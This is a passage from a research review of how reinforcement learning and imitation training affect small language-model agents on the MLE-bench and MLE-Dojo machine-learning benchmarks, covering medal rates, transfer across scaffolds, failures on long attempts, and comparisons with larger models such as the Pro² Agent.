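| 14B | AIRA | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 30B | ReAct | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 30B | AIDE | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 30B | AIRA | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Total | | 22 | 22 | 32 |

Reinforcement learning didn't lower the number of medals in any of the six combinations, and it added ten in total. Imitation added none overall. The six combinations reuse the same tasks and only two trained models, so they aren't independent tests, but the overall pattern is more convincing than any single result.

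In AIDE, the 30B model won three medals both with and without training, and training didn't change the number of tasks on which it beat the median human. AIDE's fixed rules may already supply much of what training teaches, since the untrained 30B model submitted valid files on 21 of the 22 tasks there. But this can't fully explain the result, because the 14B model gained three medals with training in AIRA, where the untrained version already submitted a valid file every time.

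Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) transferred badly to MLE-Dojo's own scaffold. It lowered the 30B model's rate of valid submissions from 71.0% to 17.7% and the 14B model's from 27.4% to 3.2%, or two tasks out of 62. With reinforcement learning instead, the rate rose to 83.9% for the 30B model and 40.3% for the 14B model.

The imitation-trained 30B model seems to have lost more of its ability to submit valid files than of its skill at the tasks. If invalid submissions count as zero, its HumanRank of 7.3 out of 100 implies an average of about 41 on the tasks where it submitted a valid file, the same as for the untrained model. The average for the model trained with reinforcement learning is 46. Reinforcement learning raised the overall score from 29.1 to 38.6, and a little over half of that increase comes from submitting valid files more often. In the AIDE scaffold on the same benchmark, the imitation-trained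 model did nearly as well as the one trained with reinforcement learning (28.1 against 28.7), so imitation doesn't fail in every unfamiliar scaffold.

Du and colleagues provide the strongest evidence for transfer. In Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding scaffold, MLExpert won medals on 69.7% of the Lite tasks, compared with 42.4% for the untrained model. It kept most of the advantage it had in its own scaffold, even though at least two thirds of its training gain came from imitation. The examples it imitated were much more varied than Zhou and colleagues' attempts at 60 tasks, which may be why imitation transferred so much better.

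### Longer attempts

The 30B model trained with both SFT and reinforcement learning did worse when Zhou and colleagues allowed it more than 30 turns per attempt. By that point the transcript no longer fit in the context window, so the scaffold deleted older messages about failed runs. Without a record of those failures, the agent often fell into repetitive loops.

This limit seems to come more from the ReAct transcript than from the training. Cai and colleagues' agent kept improving for the full 12 hours in a loop that gives the model a fresh prompt for each change. MLExpert can take up to 3,000 steps, and its scaffold summarizes old messages and stores every script and result outside the prompt, where the model can look them up.

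### Where the trained models stand in late 2026

On MLE-bench Lite, small trained models do nearly as well as much larger ones. In Du and colleagues' scaffold, MLExpert won medals on 72.7% of the tasks, the same as GPT-5.5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, while GPT-5.6 Sol won medals on 77.3%, one task more. The larger models' percentages are consistent with a single run each, so differences of one or two tasks mean little. Kimi K3 won gold on 63.6% of the tasks and MLExpert on 50.0%, which suggests a real gap despite their equal medal rates. The comparison includes no Claude or Gemini models. The developers of the larger models may also have used reinforcement learning on similar tasks, so these results don't show how trained models compare with models that never had such training.

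The best results on all 75 tasks come from elaborate scaffolds around large models. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Pro² Agent*, report a medal rate of 70.7% with 24 hours per task, which equals the best previous result, and 76.0% with 48 hours. Their agent, developed at Google, doesn't update any weights. It keeps an explicit list of the problems that may be holding the score down, with possible solutions to each and a degree of belief $b$ in each solution. It then tests one change at a time, choosing the one with the highest priority:

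$$\text{priority} = \frac{b}{N + 1}$$

where $N$ is the number of times it has already worked on that problem. A solution with a belief of 0.8 for a problem the agent has tried three times gets a priority of 0.2, so the agent first tries a solution with a belief of 0.5 for a problem it hasn't touched. This addresses the narrow search of many agents without any training.

Chen, Peng and colleagues ran the benchmark once for each time limit, and *Praxist* (2026) also reports single runs over the 75 tasks. Chan and colleagues recommend at least three runs. Entries on their leaderboard with three runs typically have a standard error of about 1 point, so the gain of four tasks from the extra 24 hours is probably not just luck. The leaderboard lists an agent called Disarray at 77.8%, but its developers disclosed that it uses leaked test labels.

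Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AIDE, the agent that Yang and colleagues' small models beat by 22%, has a medal rate of 7.6% on the full benchmark, a tenth of the current best.

None of the five training studies reports results on all 75 tasks, and the 53 outside the Lite set are much harder. MLEvolve, an agent that uses Gemini 3 Pro, won medals on 80.3% of the Lite tasks, 57.9% of the medium ones and 42.2% of the hardest. R&D-Agent with OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 won medals on 51.5% of the Lite tasks, the same rate as Cai and colleagues' agent, and on 30.2% of the full benchmark. Most agents with Lite rates between 68% and 76%, close to MLExpert's, win medals on 44% to 56% of the full benchmark. A small model's medal rate might fall further on tasks that take an experienced engineer a day or more. Zhou and colleagues can't easily check this for their models, because they used many of the harder tasks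 as seeds for training. Du and colleagues could run the full test, as could Cai and colleagues, because both groups kept all the MLE-bench competitions out of their training data.
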